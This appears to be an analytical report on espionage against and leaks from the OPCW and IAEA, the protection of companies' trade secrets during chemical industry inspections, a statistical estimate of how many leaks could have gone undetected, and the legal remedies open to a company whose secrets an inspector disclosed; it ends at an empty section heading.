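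The Russian operation of 2018 was far more ambitious. Four men arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports on 10 April. Three days later they parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. Dutch military intelligence, working with the British, interrupted them and put them on a plane to Moscow the same day. The Dutch government did not make the operation public until 4 October, when it published photographs of the men and their equipment. That day the United States announced criminal charges against seven Russian officers, including the four. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the men's trip routine.

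The OPCW was handling two cases that mattered to Moscow. On 12 April it had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and its Fact-Finding Mission was about to begin work on Douma. The Dutch also said the four men had planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. Both inspectorates depend on outside laboratories, which an intelligence service may find easier to get into than headquarters.

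Russia apparently had another source. On 14 April, the day after the expulsions, Lavrov announced that the Spiez laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the Salisbury samples, and said that Russia had learned this in confidence. The OPCW does not publicly name the laboratories it uses in such cases. A few days later, its Director-General explained that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample, which the organisation sends out to test a laboratory's accuracy. The finding was therefore real, although Lavrov was wrong about what it meant.

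Nobody has publicly explained how he knew. Russia may have held part of the material lawfully, since Britain had asked the OPCW to give its full confidential report to every member state. The report is less likely to have named the laboratory. This disclosure is more troubling than the attempt from the car outside headquarters because it succeeded and let a government use a technical detail out of context before the OPCW could reply.

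The full report also reached Jan Marsalek, a senior executive of the collapsed German payments company Wirecard, who had no right to it. The Financial Times reported in July 2020 that he had shown confidential OPCW papers about Salisbury to traders in London two years earlier, apparently to impress them. Marsalek had fled Germany a few weeks before the story appeared, and British prosecutors later said that he had directed a spy ring for Russia. Suspicion fell on his native Austria, whose government had lawfully received a set of the papers, and the Austrian authorities opened an investigation. If the suspicion is right, the leak came from a state, and the person responsible did not need to break into the OPCW.

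States that help govern and fund an inspectorate also spy on it, as inspected states and their friends do. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had listened to dozens of telephone calls between Iranian diplomats and Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General. According to the newspaper's sources, American officials were looking for material to help remove him and found no sign of wrongdoing. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had always assumed such things went on. The United States wanted to know what ElBaradei said in private even though it sat on the agency's Board, paid a large share of its budget and routinely received its reports.

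### Iran's charge that inspections helped its enemies

Iran claims that information from IAEA inspections reached Israel, and that Israel used it to sabotage nuclear plants and kill scientists.

Iran was linking the IAEA to attacks on its nuclear programme by January 2012, when a bomb in Tehran killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran told the Security Council that the killers might have used information from the agency's interviews with scientists and from United Nations sanctions lists. The agency rejected this. That September the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Fereydoun Abbasi, who had himself survived a bomb in 2010, told the agency's General Conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated it. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant in August and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit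 the next morning. However, inspectors went to Fordow regularly, and an agency that was helping saboteurs would have had good reason to stay away that day.

In its note of 3 June 2025, Iran makes a different accusation, that the agency based its report on documents from Israel, a state that Iran accuses of sabotage, attacks and assassinations. Iran does not allege in the note that the agency gave Israel any information in return. It also claims that someone had contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad, and Iranian officials had shown a Deputy Director General what they called evidence of this on 28 May. If Israel had planted uranium at those sites and then told the inspectors where to look, it would not have needed any secrets from them.

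Four days after Iran sent this note, its state broadcaster announced that Iranian intelligence had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. In a report published with Iran International's *Iran threatens retaliation ahead of likely censure at IAEA board meeting* (2025), the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, promised to release the documents soon. He described infiltration and the recruitment of sources in Israel, but Iran offered no evidence at that stage. A former Israeli police official doubted that hackers could have reached such material. Ronen Solomon, an analyst, thought the claim could be a psychological operation and saw it as an attempt to copy Israel's theft of the Iranian archive.

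On 12 June the Iranian outlet IranView24 published the first documents, which Iranian media used to accuse Grossi of cooperating with Israel. According to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025), the documents did not appear to contain any concrete evidence. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and Iran International is a broadcaster hostile to the Iranian government, so neither wanted to believe the story. Still, no independent organisation is known to have authenticated the documents, and Israel did not officially confirm that it had lost any.

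Even genuine letters between Grossi and Israeli officials would not prove the charge, because Israel is a member of the IAEA and its diplomats, like those of other members, write to the Director General. A convincing document would contain something that only the inspectors could have known, such as the unpublished layout of a hall at Natanz, and some sign that it came from them.

Iran repeated the charge at the Board's meeting in September 2026. Javan Online, the website of an Iranian newspaper, published much of the statement. Iran's delegation said that past breaches of confidentiality at the agency had exposed sensitive information, which others then misused to help sabotage nuclear facilities under safeguards. It called on the agency to handle such cases properly and criticised the Board for staying silent about the attacks on Iran. In the published text, the delegation did not name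 a facility, a date or a person responsible.

Two months later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made the charge against Grossi personally. In an interview with the Russian broadcaster RT, quoted in Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), he said that Grossi had become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them". Eslami did not specify the information or the recipients. The IAEA did not immediately respond.

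The only disclosure Iran can point to is a set of public remarks that Grossi made in Washington in March 2026. Iran's mission in Vienna called them "deeply troubling", according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Speaking there was tactless at best, since he was also meeting officials of the Trump administration, which had just gone to war with Iran again. But he said of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that it was underground, that inspectors had not visited it and that the agency did not know its status. Inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began in June 2025 but had to cancel, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times. Because the agency had never entered the plant, it cannot have given an attacker the floor plan.

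The agency did hold a great deal of information about older plants such as Natanz that could leak. According to Iran's own note, inspectors carried out 493 inspections across the country in 2024 and checked the design of facilities 144 times. Anyone planning sabotage would want the records of that work. Iran can reasonably ask whether they are safe, and the question is harder to dismiss because the agency found that Iran itself had obtained confidential files. If one intelligence service could obtain the agency's files, others may have done so too, with or without help from the staff.

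However, Israel had other ways to learn what it needed. The archive it stole in 2018 contained Iran's own records of the weapons programme. The Security Council had also published the names of some of the scientists. Resolution 1747 of March 2007 imposed sanctions on Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in November 2020. The entry for Fakhrizadeh recorded that the agency had asked to interview him. Publishing a sanctions list does not breach confidentiality, but Iran can fairly argue that the agency's interest in a man helped to single him out. And if Iran is right that representatives of every member state could read the Board's documents on the agency's website, Israel could read the reports on Iran without anyone's help.

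The one proven case of a country using inspections to spy did not involve the OPCW, and the main body involved was the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), not the IAEA. The Security Council set up UNSCOM in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile weapons. It borrowed most of its experts and much of its equipment from governments. Iraq accused it for years of spying for the United States, and many people thought this was an excuse for obstructing inspections. In January 1999, weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, American newspapers cited American officials as saying that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence. In March the Washington Post reported that American services had for three years hidden agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling the commission.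 Iraq's accusation was therefore partly true, but Iraq had also hidden weapons, many of which the commission had found and destroyed. The commission's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had let the United States use it for spying. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees.

IAEA inspectors are already employees of the agency, which removes the simplest way of repeating what happened in Iraq, but states may still distrust them because of their nationality. A state may refuse individual inspectors under its safeguards agreement, and Iran withdrew its approval of some of the agency's experienced inspectors in response to what it called the political action of Britain, France and Germany at the Board. In its May 2025 report, the agency complained that this weakened its ability to inspect. Iran replied that it could not be expected to fully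 trust inspectors from such states, and pointed out that 125 inspectors still worked in the agency's Iran office.

The dispute over passports soon mattered less. The IAEA (2025) reported to its Board that by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, and it also stopped sending reports on its nuclear material. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that inspectors had visited only one Iranian facility since the bombing, the nuclear power station at Bushehr, most recently for four days in September.

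## Company secrets in industry inspections and the few breaches reported

The people who took or leaked OPCW and IAEA files were mostly interested in weapons programmes and poison attacks. But OPCW inspectors do most of their work at ordinary factories that make chemicals for farming, medicine and industry. These visits took up 63% of their working days in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The companies that own the factories usually have no weapons to hide, but want to keep trade secrets from competitors.

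### What the chemical industry feared

Before the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies raised the worry that inspections could expose their trade secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, gives a full account in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). The large manufacturers supported the ban, but a chemical company's profit often comes from small differences in know-how, such as the order in which ingredients enter a reactor or a slightly different temperature at one step. Companies leave much of this know-how unpatented, so they lose their advantage if it leaks. They avoid patents partly because a patent has to describe the invention publicly, which helps rivals in countries that don't enforce patents.

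An inspector could learn company secrets without access to locked files. A label on a drum may name the supplier, a dial may show the temperature of a reaction, and residue from a valve may reveal what else the plant makes.

A US government trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, showed that a trained engineer can learn commercially valuable information by looking around and reading records. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant, and the organisers asked him to gather as much of this information as he could. In two and a half days, he worked out enough of the process to save a competitor significant time and money. The test was harsher than a real inspection, because he had no other duties and his hosts watched him less closely than the rest of the team.

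The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that many spies would use inspections to steal company secrets. A spy would have to get assigned to the right plant, know what to look for, and find it on a route agreed in advance. Bribing an employee would be easier. In a 1992 survey of American companies, eight of the eleven chemical firms that replied reported attempts to steal their secrets. Current or former employees were involved in 37% of the incidents these firms reported, and foreign firms or governments in 35%. These percentages are rough, since only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed replied, and victims may have been more likely to do so. The office concluded that inspections would add only marginally to a threat the industry already faced.

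The office was more worried about recruitment. The engineers who best understand a chemical plant have usually worked for a chemical company and may want to go back to one. Inspectors might also reveal secrets by accident when discussing work with colleagues. Some analysts wanted to keep former inspectors out of private industry for at least five years, and the office suggested permanent careers to give them less reason to sell what they knew. The OPCW instead generally limits its staff to seven years' service, so people with recent knowledge of many companies' plants regularly have to look for new jobs.

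### An inspection from the company's side

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and closely related chemicals with almost no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A fourth category covers the much larger number of plants that make unlisted organic chemicals with equipment that could also make toxic ones. The table combines the OPCW's figures for 2024 with the time limits in the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for companies expecting inspectors.

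| Type of site | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | No limit | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 120 hours | 24 hours | 4,441 | 137 |

The inspectors may take up to another 24 hours to write their report.

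In Britain, an official telephones the company as soon as the OPCW's notice of an inspection arrives. Usually two to four inspectors come, and two officials and a scientist from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down normally escort them throughout. Before the team leaves the airport, the escorts check its equipment against a list of approved items.

The inspectors arrive knowing little about how the plant works, because companies do not have to declare their manufacturing processes. The company explains its processes in an opening briefing of up to three hours, which gives it some control over what the inspectors learn first. The inspectors then tour the site and can ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and disused plants, as well as the places that make the declared chemicals. They work from a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave.

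After the tour, the inspectors go through the accounts. At a site that handles scheduled chemicals, they compare what came in with what went out to check that none has gone missing. Suppose a plant starts the year with 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, makes 40, uses 30 and sells 12. It should have 3 tonnes left. If the inspectors can account for only 1 tonne, the company has to explain the other 2. The inspectors need production logs, purchase records and sales invoices for this calculation, covering the last three years at a Schedule 2 site and the previous year at a Schedule 3 site.

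The UK government advises Schedule 2 sites to have sales invoices and raw-material purchase records ready for inspectors, along with operating procedures and piping diagrams. Invoices normally name the customer, so inspectors who check them will learn some of what a competitor would like to know. This is more access than the US Office of Technology Assessment expected in 1993, when it thought companies should not have to open their lists of suppliers and customers.

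A company can use managed access to limit what inspectors learn. It may cover unrelated equipment, log off computers, clear papers from offices, or restrict how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It may also let inspectors choose a filing cabinet or set of documents at random, then redact confidential details unrelated to the inspection. The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use would look suspicious. If the company withholds so much that inspectors cannot check its declaration, they can record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member state that the country is breaking the treaty. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution.

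Disputes rarely go that far. The OPCW's inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024. They found problems needing further attention at 11 of the 200 sites, and in 108 inspections they recommended adding information to the declaration. Companies therefore seem to have made paperwork mistakes much more often than they blocked an inspection to protect a secret.

Some documents can stay at the plant between visits. In an earlier American trial, the host company installed a locked container for drawings that inspectors would need again. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or descriptions of operating procedures.

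Inspectors seldom take samples, although chemical analysis was one of industry's main fears. Between 2015 and 2024 they did so in 55 of 1,923 industry inspections, or about 3%. In Britain the plant's own staff draw the sample while inspectors and officials watch, and it is analysed on site if possible. A sample goes to an outside laboratory only as a last resort and with the government's agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment had also discussed software that would show whether a sample contained a banned chemical and hide everything else. The software would miss a new poison not yet in its library.

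Before the team leaves, the company and the officials read the draft report, point out errors and sensitive passages, and agree on its classification. The officials then check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are carrying no documents that the company has not agreed to release. This last check answers a concern that the Office of Technology Assessment raised in 1993, when it described a scenario in which someone builds a hidden memory chip into an instrument.

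The procedure has two gaps. Inspectors send a situation report to The Hague at the end of each day, so some information leaves the plant before anyone has reviewed the final text. The procedure also cannot stop inspectors from leaving with what they remember, and the engineer at Luling would have needed to take nothing more.

Other countries use similar escorts. In the training manual *Chemical Industry Inspections*, India's National Authority instructs escort officers to protect the plant's confidential information and to help the inspectors with anything unclear. The escorts may watch every step of the inspection and ask for copies of the data the OPCW gathers about the plant. If someone later suspects a leak, the company can at least compare the leaked information with what the inspectors recorded.

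### Nuclear designs that stay on the premises

The IAEA has a stronger protection for documents, because Iran and other states can keep sensitive designs on their own premises. A thief who broke into the agency's computers in Vienna would not find them there. The state must make the drawings available again whenever inspectors need to check something, since the agency uses design information to decide where to put its cameras and seals. Inspectors still know what they have read, and they can walk through the plant and compare it with the drawings.

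Some owners also hide equipment. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the nuclear material without seeing the whole machines. Critics suspected Brazil had other reasons for hiding them. Hiding equipment can easily raise such suspicion even when the commercial motive is genuine.

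Companies that design new types of reactor may have to share their secrets earlier. The IAEA is working with member states on safeguards for molten salt reactors, very small reactors and other types that few countries have built. The aim is to build safeguards into the plant while engineers can still change the design. This should make inspections cheaper and less disruptive, but the agency may learn about a commercial design years before the plant opens.

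### The record of inspections and breaches

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine, and was doing 241 a year at the time. The number fell to about 80 a year during the pandemic and was back up to 200 in 2024. Adding the yearly totals for 2016 to 2024 to those 3,000 gives at least 4,682 inspections. The true total is probably about 80 to 100 higher, because this sum leaves out the last months of 2015.

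There is no comparable count of lost trade secrets. The Douma papers, the leaked reports on Iran and the Salisbury file were all about weapons, attacks or nuclear programmes, and none is known to have contained a company's manufacturing secret.

The OPCW publishes a count of member states' errors in handling confidential information, which fell from 25 in 2023 to 10 in 2024 after training for their officials. The OPCW did not say what the information was or whether it reached an outsider, so these were not necessarily breaches. But governments send their companies' declarations to the OPCW and receive inspection reports back, so some of the errors may have concerned company information. Companies' secrets could therefore leak through the national officials who escort inspectors, as well as through the inspectors themselves.

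The best evidence on the IAEA dates from 1993, when the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that no member state or plant operator had ever complained to the agency about a compromised trade secret. Its source was a personal communication from Lawrence Scheinman, a nuclear policy scholar at Cornell University who sat on the study's advisory panel. He was well placed to know, but the absence of complaints does not prove there were no leaks. The agency's safeguards report for 2025 includes no count of breaches.

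Cases that newspapers missed might appear in the report that the OPCW's Director-General must make to member states every year on how the Secretariat has handled confidential information. They might also appear in the published judgments of the Geneva tribunal that heard Whelan's case, since an inspector dismissed for selling secrets might well appeal there.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission seems never to have had a dispute to settle. The documents from 1997 to 2022 on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page include no decision in a dispute. They are mostly the Commission's rules and amendments, along with a member's resignation and the reports of its first two meetings. The OPCW's news headlines about the Commission cover only electing a chairperson, reviewing procedures and preparing for a case. At its twentieth annual meeting, in May 2018, the members practised on a simulated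 dispute, and the Deputy Director-General called them well equipped to act "if called upon" (OPCW, 2018).

The Commission was still meeting yearly in October 2025. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), a blog's copy of an OPCW text, describes its powers and lists its members but mentions no past case. The OPCW does not state outright in any of these texts that the Commission has never had a case. The Commission could have mediated a dispute privately, but that is less likely given 27 years of meetings with no published decision.

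### What silence proves

Governments may have brought no cases because inspectors leaked nothing, but a company's complaint has to pass through several stages before it becomes public.

The company first has to notice the loss. Often the first sign is that a foreign competitor starts selling a similar product more cheaply, which can have innocent explanations. The American manufacturer Rohm and Haas knew that it had lost something, but it still spent more than five years investigating the theft of a formula for latex paint before tracing it to an Australian competitor that was making an identical product. No inspectors were involved in that case. A firm that suspected an inspector would also have to rule out its own employees, its suppliers and anyone who had bought the product and analysed it.

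The company might then keep quiet. Customers and investors don't like to hear that a company has lost its secrets, and it has little chance of compensation. It would also have to persuade its government to take the complaint to the Confidentiality Commission.

Investigations of breaches might also stay secret. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces draft rules from the negotiations on inspections for the treaty against biological weapons. Under these rules, the report of an inquiry into a breach would have remained confidential, and member states would have received a version without the sensitive details. The negotiations failed in 2001, so the rules never took effect, but they show that diplomats who wanted strict protection for companies also expected to keep evidence of its failure from the public. The OPCW did publish a report on the Douma leak, but by then the leaked paper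 had been online for almost nine months.

Official confidentiality can apply even to information that is widely known. In its figures for 2024, the OPCW still refers to one country that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that country classified its own name as Highly Protected. Arms control writers have for years identified the country as South Korea.

However, the lack of reports is some evidence that serious breaches are rare. Industry representatives meet national officials every year (the eleventh meeting was in October 2024), and companies can complain there without naming the culprit in public. Trade associations that lobbied for strict protection in the 1990s would have had good reason to use a scandal. So would Russia and Syria, which spent years trying to discredit the OPCW over Douma. A flagrant case, such as an inspector caught with a rival's recipe, would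 have been hard to hide from all of them.

### How many leaks could have stayed hidden

A calculation shows how much reassurance a record with no known leaks can give. If each inspection leads to a leak with probability *p*, and each leak becomes public with probability *d*, then one inspection produces a publicly known leak with probability *pd*. The chance that *n* inspections produce none is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−*npd*) when *pd* is small.

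Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when *npd* is about 3, and so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*).

For the first 3,000 inspections, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.1% if every leak becomes public. If only one leak in ten does, the limit is 1%, or about 30 leaks.

The true count may not be zero, because an obscure tribunal judgment or annual report could contain a case. One such case would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. The table uses the larger total of 4,682 inspections.

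| Share of leaks that become public | Upper limit with no known case | Upper limit with one known case |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06% of inspections (3 leaks) | 0.1% (5 leaks) |
| One in ten | 0.6% (30 leaks) | 1% (47 leaks) |
| One in a hundred | 6% (300 leaks) | 10% (about 470 leaks) |

With no known case, up to 3/*d* leaks could have occurred, however many inspections there have been. The extra inspections since 2015 lower the upper limit on the leak rate, but not this total.

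So the result depends mainly on *d*, which nobody has measured. It is probably close to 1 for people who want the information made public, like whoever sent Henderson's engineering assessment to a website. It must be much lower for people who sell secrets, because the buyer also wants to keep them secret. Iran's early acquisition of IAEA papers became known only because Israel stole the archive that mentioned it. A company that bought a rival's recipe would be just as discreet, and few companies have their archives stolen and shown to the press. Fewer than one in ten thefts of trade secrets may therefore be discovered.

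The formula also treats inspections as independent, but a dishonest inspector would probably steal from more than one plant. Suppose 300 people have worked as industry inspectors since 1997 and a few of them sold whatever they saw. Then *n* should be the 300 inspectors, not the 4,682 visits. With no known case, up to 1% of inspectors could have been dishonest if all such people would have been caught, and up to 10%, or 30 people, if only one in ten would have been. The problem is worse for the IAEA, because its inspectors return repeatedly to the same plants and each visit adds little evidence about the risk to other owners.

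These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and a clean record is equally compatible with no leaks at all. They also cover only leaks through inspections. The OPCW holds declarations on 5,502 industrial facilities, including many it has never visited, and it reported that hackers continued to target its staff with sophisticated attacks in 2024. Hackers who got into those declarations could steal company information without an inspector, though they would learn less about how each plant works than they would from an inspection.

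A company's risk of a leak depends on how often inspectors visit. They visit a British Schedule 2 site every three or four years, or five to seven times in two decades. If one leak in ten becomes public and there has been no known case, the risk is at most 0.6% per visit, which adds up to an upper limit of between 3% and 4.5% over twenty years. An ordinary chemical plant has about a 3% chance of a visit in any year, so its risk over the same period would be at most about 0.4%.

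## What a company could recover if an inspector disclosed its secrets

Suppose a chemical company in Ohio makes an ingredient for weedkillers. An OPCW inspector visits the plant, remembers the temperature and catalyst for one reaction, and later sells them to a foreign competitor. Within a year the competitor is making the same ingredient more cheaply, and the Ohio company has lost $30 million in sales. The OPCW's rules might lead to punishment for the people responsible, but they don't provide compensation, so any money the company recovered would depend mostly on American law.

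### The complaint and the investigation

The company can write to the OPCW itself, but it would do better to persuade the US government to complain, because an allegation from a member state obliges the Director-General to investigate. Under the OPCW policy, the government should, if possible, describe the information, the time and place of the breach, and the damage. Only the company knows most of this, so it would have to tell the government exactly which secret it had lost.

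The Director-General first decides whether there is a case to answer. If there is, he can keep the inspector away from certain files or suspend him while the investigation continues. Investigators may consult representatives of the company, but only if a government nominates them.

The full report goes to those directly involved in the investigation, including the accused inspector and the state that complained. Other member states can ask for a version without the confidential details. The policy doesn't mention the company whose secret was disclosed, so the company may depend on its government for the evidence it needs to sue.

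### Punishing the inspector and the competitor

The investigators judge how serious a breach is by whether it was deliberate, whether it broke a specific undertaking such as a secrecy agreement, how much damage it did, and whether anyone gained from it. Selling a manufacturing process to a competitor would be serious by all of these measures. The Director-General would have to discipline the inspector, but the policy does not provide for paying the company any Provident Fund money the inspector forfeits. The inspector could also appeal, as Whelan did successfully against his censure over Douma.

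The Ohio case would meet the OPCW's conditions for waiving the inspector's immunity so that a court could try him. But the Director-General could still refuse, and the inspector could contest a waiver. The company could argue that immunity never applied because selling secrets is not an official act, but the OPCW's policy assumes that a waiver is necessary.

After a waiver, a member state should start legal proceedings if the Director-General or an affected state asks it to. That member state could be the United States, where the inspector learned the secret, or the country where he lives or where he sold it. Under the policy, each state decides whether its courts have jurisdiction. If he has moved to a country outside the Convention, the Director-General can only ask member states for permission to encourage that country to act.

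The competitor has no immunity. If the investigation finds that a company profited from a breach, the OPCW may require that company's government to take legal action. But that government may be reluctant to punish a company that has just won business from an American rival.

### Why the OPCW would not pay

The Ohio company cannot recover its $30 million from the OPCW. According to paragraph 22 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by members of the Technical Secretariat. The paragraph does not mention thefts by outsiders, so if hackers had stolen the process data from the OPCW's computers, the United States could argue that the exemption did not apply. But the Annex does not provide for compensation in that case either.

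Negotiators knew about this gap before the treaty took effect. The Preparatory Commission, which was drawing up the OPCW's detailed rules, asked an expert group to discuss any further proposals on compensation for losses. The group reported in June 1995 that nobody had made one (Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report*, 1995). It had little time and concentrated on other tasks, and it recommended that governments and the Secretariat keep studying the question. It also had not settled which national courts could try an inspector after a waiver.

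The group also noted that its draft policy did not prescribe how states should provide compensation, and suggested that they could address this in separate agreements with the OPCW. The 2006 version of the OPCW's policy still contained almost the same statement. Governments may have been reluctant to go further because they fund the OPCW, so any damages would have come out of their own contributions.

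### What the Confidentiality Commission could add

If the US government was not satisfied with the Director-General's report, either side could take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. Under the draft procedures in the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997), the United States would file a claim, estimating the damage and stating the remedy it wanted. The OPCW would have 30 days to reply, and the Commission would then offer mediation.

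If mediation failed, the Commission could hold a hearing or, if both sides agreed, appoint five of its members to a conciliation panel. It could ask the Director-General to investigate further and to protect evidence at the plant. The company would not be a party to the dispute, but the Commission could let it make submissions as a third party with a "substantial interest".

The Commission would then report whether a breach had occurred, who was responsible and how much damage it had caused. It could find that the Ohio company had lost $30 million and recommend a remedy. But the OPCW would not have to follow the recommendation and could still rely on its exemption from liability. The finding might be more useful to the company as evidence in a national court.

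If an official in the competitor's country had arranged the sale, the United States might prefer to bring a case against that country, because the Commission can give a binding ruling on a dispute between two governments if both agree to it in advance. The 1997 draft refers to arbitration rules for disputes between states and international organisations, but the OPCW's policy does not offer binding arbitration for such disputes.

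The Commission's first members were concerned about its independence. They recommended that the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague, handle the Commission's paperwork, because the OPCW's own legal office could appear to have a conflict of interest.

### How American law fills the gap

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 treats what an OPCW inspector does under the Convention as an action of the US government for a public purpose. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case brought by Monsanto, that trade secrets can count as property. The Ohio company can therefore sue the US government for what a foreign inspector did.

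The executive order in the U.S. Code's *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999) made the State Department responsible for carrying out the Act. The company's claim would go through these steps:

1. The company tells the State Department that it intends to sue, at least a year before filing. During that year the department must seek redress through diplomacy and other means, including those in the Convention.
2. The company sues in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the US government.
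3. It presents enough evidence to suggest that an OPCW official or inspector disclosed or took its information without permission.
4. The government then has to disprove the claim.

The fourth step helps the company a great deal, because companies can rarely prove how a secret got out. The court must also consider how valuable the information was, how easily others could have obtained it, and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. The competitor's new product would count in the company's favour. The government would probably look for another source of the leak, such as a former employee or a supplier.

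The company could also claim damages in a federal district court for a tort (a civil wrong), such as misuse of a trade secret. The government cannot rely on its usual immunity from lawsuits in either case. But the company would be in an awkward position, because the State Department would have to help it for a year before the government became its opponent. The government would also hold the OPCW's full report.

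The Act also allows the company to sue the foreign competitor in a US court, whether or not the company wins against the government. But a judgment would be worth little if the competitor had no assets in the United States and courts in its own country refused to enforce it.

If the U.S. government has to pay, it tries to get the money back. The Attorney General can sue the inspector's home country if the inspector acted on that country's orders and it refuses to reimburse the United States. The U.S. Code also requires sanctions.

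| Target | Minimum length | Condition | How the sanctions can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector | Ten years | The United States has been held liable for what he did | Full compensation to the United States |
| A foreign company that knowingly helped or encouraged the disclosure | Ten years | The United States has been held liable for what the inspector did | Full compensation to the United States |
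| A foreign country that knowingly helped or encouraged the disclosure | Five years | The President finds persuasive evidence against it | Full compensation, or a presidential waiver on national security grounds |

A company under sanctions cannot buy American arms or export-controlled goods or borrow from American banks, and the President must block transactions in its property in the United States in order to recover the money. These penalties are severe for a company that trades internationally but would have little effect on one that sells only at home. The United States must also refuse visas to people who traffic in such secrets, and to their spouses and minor children.

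The Act's secrecy rules appear two sections after the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals*. The government may not release a company's confidential business information in response to a freedom-of-information request. There are several exceptions:

- The government passes information to the OPCW and other member states as the Convention requires.
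- Congressional committees with responsibility for the subject can obtain it by written request.
- Other federal agencies can use it to enforce the law.
- The government can release it if it decides that this is in the national interest. The company normally gets 30 days' notice and a chance to object at a hearing.

A US official who knowingly and wilfully makes a forbidden disclosure faces up to five years in prison, and a court can confiscate property. The U.S. Code applies the same penalties to OPCW staff, but an American prosecutor would need the Director-General to waive the inspector's immunity.

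The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, requires the company to tell the American officials escorting the inspectors which information is confidential. The officials can then arrange for the OPCW to handle it accordingly. Under the bureau's *Disclosure of confidential business information*, which was in force in February 2026, the government's policy is to classify such information as Protected or Highly Protected when inspectors receive it.

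The rules for written declarations give less protection to some plants. The bureau automatically treats most of the detailed entries on Schedule 2 and 3 forms as confidential, but none of the entries on the form for plants making unlisted organic chemicals. Owners of those plants must identify any secrets in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would hurt them. If the Ohio company had never told anyone that its catalyst was confidential, the government could use that failure against it in court.

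### Companies elsewhere and the IAEA

Few of these remedies would help if the plant were in another country. Two American lawyers, Tanzman and Kellman (2000), described penalties for unlawful disclosure of up to two years in prison in Britain and ten in South Africa in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, a paper mainly about protecting companies' declarations. They noted that the owner of a secret can usually sue a private person who discloses it. They thought countries could fine OPCW staff, but only after their immunity was waived. Intellectual property treaties did not help much, because none had a specific procedure for disputes arising from the Convention.

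Tanzman and Kellman wrote that many countries treat confidential business information as property that the government cannot take without paying for it. A company in one of these countries could bring a claim like the Ohio company's, but it would first have to persuade a court that the government was responsible for what an OPCW inspector did. American law already makes the government responsible. Australian law seems to rule this out, because the country's act on the Convention, published by the Federal Register of Legislation (1994), has a section headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc."

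If the dishonest inspector worked for the IAEA, the Ohio company could not use the 1998 Act against the US government, because the Act covers only the OPCW's staff and American officials. The IAEA's Director General could discipline the inspector, as Greco explained in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991), when negotiators were considering the IAEA as a model for the OPCW.

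The inspected state might have a stronger claim against the IAEA than against the OPCW, because the IAEA's model safeguards agreement does not exempt the agency from liability for breaches of confidentiality. Under the agreement, the state and the agency settle claims for damage in accordance with international law, and either can take an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. But only the state and the agency are parties to the agreement, so the company would again need its government to bring the claim and pass on any money.

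### Whether anyone has used these remedies

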